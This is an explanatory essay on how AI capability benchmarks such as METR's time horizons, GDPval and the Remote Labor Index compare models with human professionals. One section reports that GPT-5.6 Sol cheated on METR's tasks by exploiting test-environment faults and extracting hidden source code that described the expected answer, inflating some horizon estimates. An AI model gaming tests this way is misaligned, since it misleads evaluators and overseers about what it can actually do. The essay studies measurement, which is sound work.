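*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing systems with people's actual success rate at each task length instead of with a fixed 50%. A system's horizon would then be the point where its curve crosses the human one. If the two curves are almost parallel, however, a small error can move that point enormously. A related post is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is more than 800,000 years. A calculation in the discussion there shows how much the result depends on the human data: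 if better-paid people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by this method would be 35.9 minutes.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

As models approach the limit of METR's tasks, even the ordinary method becomes imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model failed too few tasks to show where its ability ended.

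With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring rule became a larger problem than the shortage of hard tasks. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

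| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, although every value comes from the same attempts. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. This suits a user who needs the task done as instructed, but it may understate what the model could do without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with completing a long task when it may only have found the answer. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids both judgments, but it leaves no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

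METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models kept improving quickly at some tasks but were weaker at those that required judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

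### GDPval and the professional's own work

Another approach is to compare models' finished work with that of professionals, without converting it into time. For OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their jobs, covering 44 occupations, and supplied their own finished work for each. A task might ask for a legal memo, a sales forecast or a nursing report.

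Other experts in the same occupation judged the work on 220 of the tasks. They saw the request and ranked the finished documents without being told who had produced them. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than the professional's.

This result was close to parity but below it, because ties count in the model's favour. If 10% of comparisons are ties and the two sides win equally often, the model gets 55%. Disagreement among the judges also pulls scores towards 50%. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, about what one would expect if each had an 82% chance of recognising the better work. Under that simple assumption, a model whose work is truly better on 30% of tasks would appear to win 37%.

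Some later users of GDPval replace the experts with AI models, which is much cheaper. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three AI judges agreed with one another in 72% to 77% of comparisons, a rate similar to the experts'. This does not show that the AI judges and the experts would prefer the same work. Patwardhan and colleagues' automatic grader agreed with experts 66% of the time.

A high win rate also saves less labour than it seems to. The professionals needed an average of 404 minutes per task, and GPT-5 was about 90 times faster. But experts took 109 minutes to check its work. If a professional checks each result and does the task herself whenever the model's work is worse than her own, GPT-5's win rate of 39% gives an average of:

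4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

She saves about 11% of her time. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, she would need about 464 minutes, longer than without the model. The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that a rejected draft is worthless, but it also leaves out the harm from any serious mistake she fails to notice. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic, for example because the advice was dangerous.

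### The Remote Labor Index and the client's acceptance

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of them samples of past work bought from freelancers. The projects include animations, building designs, video games and data analysis. The freelancers spent an average of 28.9 hours on a project, though half of the projects took 11.5 hours or less. An AI system receives the written brief and input files, and has to produce everything the client ordered.

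Three evaluators then decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the result as the commissioned work, using the freelancer's version for comparison. The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six of the 240.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Human work used for comparison | Documents and files by vetted professionals | Completed freelance projects |
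| Average working time | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Standard | At least as good in an expert's view | Acceptable to a reasonable client |
| Best result at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5 at launch | 39.0% | 1.7% |

Both sets of results come from 2025 models, so they no longer describe the best systems. But differences between models cannot explain the gap, because GPT-5 scored 39% on one benchmark and under 2% on the other at about the same time.

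The standard of acceptance is unlikely to explain the difference either. A client may accept work that is slightly worse than an expert's, and when GPT-5's work lost to an expert's on GDPval, experts most often described it as acceptable but subpar. The type of work is a more likely explanation. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while many of the freelance projects require a system to produce and check video, sound or three-dimensional designs. Evaluators found corrupted files in 17.6% of the AI systems' submissions and incomplete work in 35.7%. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Task length probably matters too, since models also did worse on GDPval's longer tasks. To separate these causes, researchers would have to judge the same projects by both standards.

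GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also differ in how they use the human professional as a reference. On GDPval, a judge can prefer the model's work to the professional's. On the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer's version is a success by definition. Mazeika and colleagues selected the projects from finished work that freelancers chose to offer, so the collection does not show how often a freelancer given one of these briefs would fail. It also combines the work of many specialists. No ordinary freelancer could match the human work on all 240 projects, since she would have to be an architect, an animator and a sound engineer.

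The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but high agreement is easier to reach when evaluators reject nearly all the work. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues audited every submission marked as successful, which is better evidence that the few successes were real. However, none of the evaluators was the actual client, who might have asked for changes instead of rejecting the work.

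### Developers who do not want to work without AI

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use work that people had already finished. To measure how much AI helps people, researchers have to observe new work done with and without it, and this is becoming harder. In the first half of 2025, METR had experienced programmers choose tasks from their own projects, then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

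METR began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) announced in February that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part in a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

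Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, six would take nine hours each and four would take two hours each. AI would reduce her total from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If she keeps those four tasks out of the study, the researchers will find a saving of only 10%.

Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for the tasks a developer submits, but those tasks no longer represent her work. If developers abandon tasks after learning they must do them without AI, even that comparison becomes unfair. Some developers did this, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. If people mostly abandon slow tasks, the average time without AI looks too short.

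The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR believes the true saving was probably larger. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from joining. The reluctance to work without AI therefore depends partly on pay. METR is considering higher pay, shorter experiments and tasks that participants cannot choose.

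### Can earlier baselines replace the unaided human?

Researchers can still observe people working without AI if they pay enough and supervise the test. For many of its human timings, METR recorded participants' screens and voices, and it discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. Even with supervision, though, the volunteers may not be typical. A programmer who is willing to work for a week without AI may have different habits from her colleagues, and programmers who have used AI throughout their careers may never have learned some of the skills the test requires.

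Researchers could instead keep using baselines from before AI assistance became common. This works well when the baseline serves as a unit of measurement. If a task took professionals two hours in 2024, researchers can use that time to compare systems from 2026 and 2028. An old baseline is much weaker evidence for deciding whether to replace today's staff, who have newer tools and may do the task differently. Some older baselines may also already reflect AI help, since the people who did RE-Bench's tasks were allowed to use AI.

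The greater difficulty is that no earlier records exist for the tasks that are now most informative. Three people's times for each of METR's 31 longest tasks would take at least 744 hours of work, even if nobody failed. The newest tasks are longer still. For lack of such measurements, researchers increasingly estimate the human side:

- **Interviews and AI estimates.** METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and people achieve the same improvement for the same money. As The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains, METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model faster. It interviewed two leading contributors and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each past improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, but METR calls the figure very uncertain.
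- **Surveys.** METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast, while their estimates of the increase in value were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people in the 2025 experiment had misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

It is encouraging that the interviews and the AI model's estimate agree, but the two contributors may not represent the rest, and the model may have learned from the same public accounts of the contest. Neither method involves observing anyone working without AI.

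### What the tasks leave out

Tests based on paid work are more relevant to employers than school-style questions because they use tasks that someone needed done. However, designers have to remove much of the work's context to make it testable. METR's original tasks are scored automatically and require no coordination with other people, and few penalize a single mistake. GDPval excludes work that depends on unwritten knowledge, private software or conversation. The Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork and projects that require talking to the client.

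Some of these omissions favour the models. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to find out what was needed. A professional at work could have asked a colleague. The omissions can also disadvantage people, such as Mercor's accountants, who had no history with the company whose books they were closing. Tests of isolated tasks remove the institutions that help people work, so the human results do not measure how the same people perform in their jobs.

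Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google imply much shorter horizons for real research tasks than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. This is a serious objection to using the chart to predict when AI will do whole jobs. It does not show that METR timed its tasks wrongly, because a system can have a long horizon on self-contained tasks and a short one on tasks that depend on knowing the organisation. Data from everyday use also depend on which tasks employees choose to give to AI.

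Studying real work keeps its context but makes the results harder to interpret. Developers in METR's second study said that AI changed which tasks they attempted and how much documentation and testing they added. Some worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made the time spent on one task hard to define. If a developer finishes in half the time but leaves out the tests, a colleague may later spend the time saved repairing the code.

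METR's small experiment on its own software combined real work with a controlled comparison. Contractors and maintainers also scored the solutions as they would when deciding whether to add them to the project. Different maintainers' scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors. The maintainers, who knew the project, were therefore much more consistent judges, and they also worked much faster. An employer deciding whether to use AI has such people available, but their times and standards apply to one project, so an evaluator cannot use them directly as a baseline for programmers in general.
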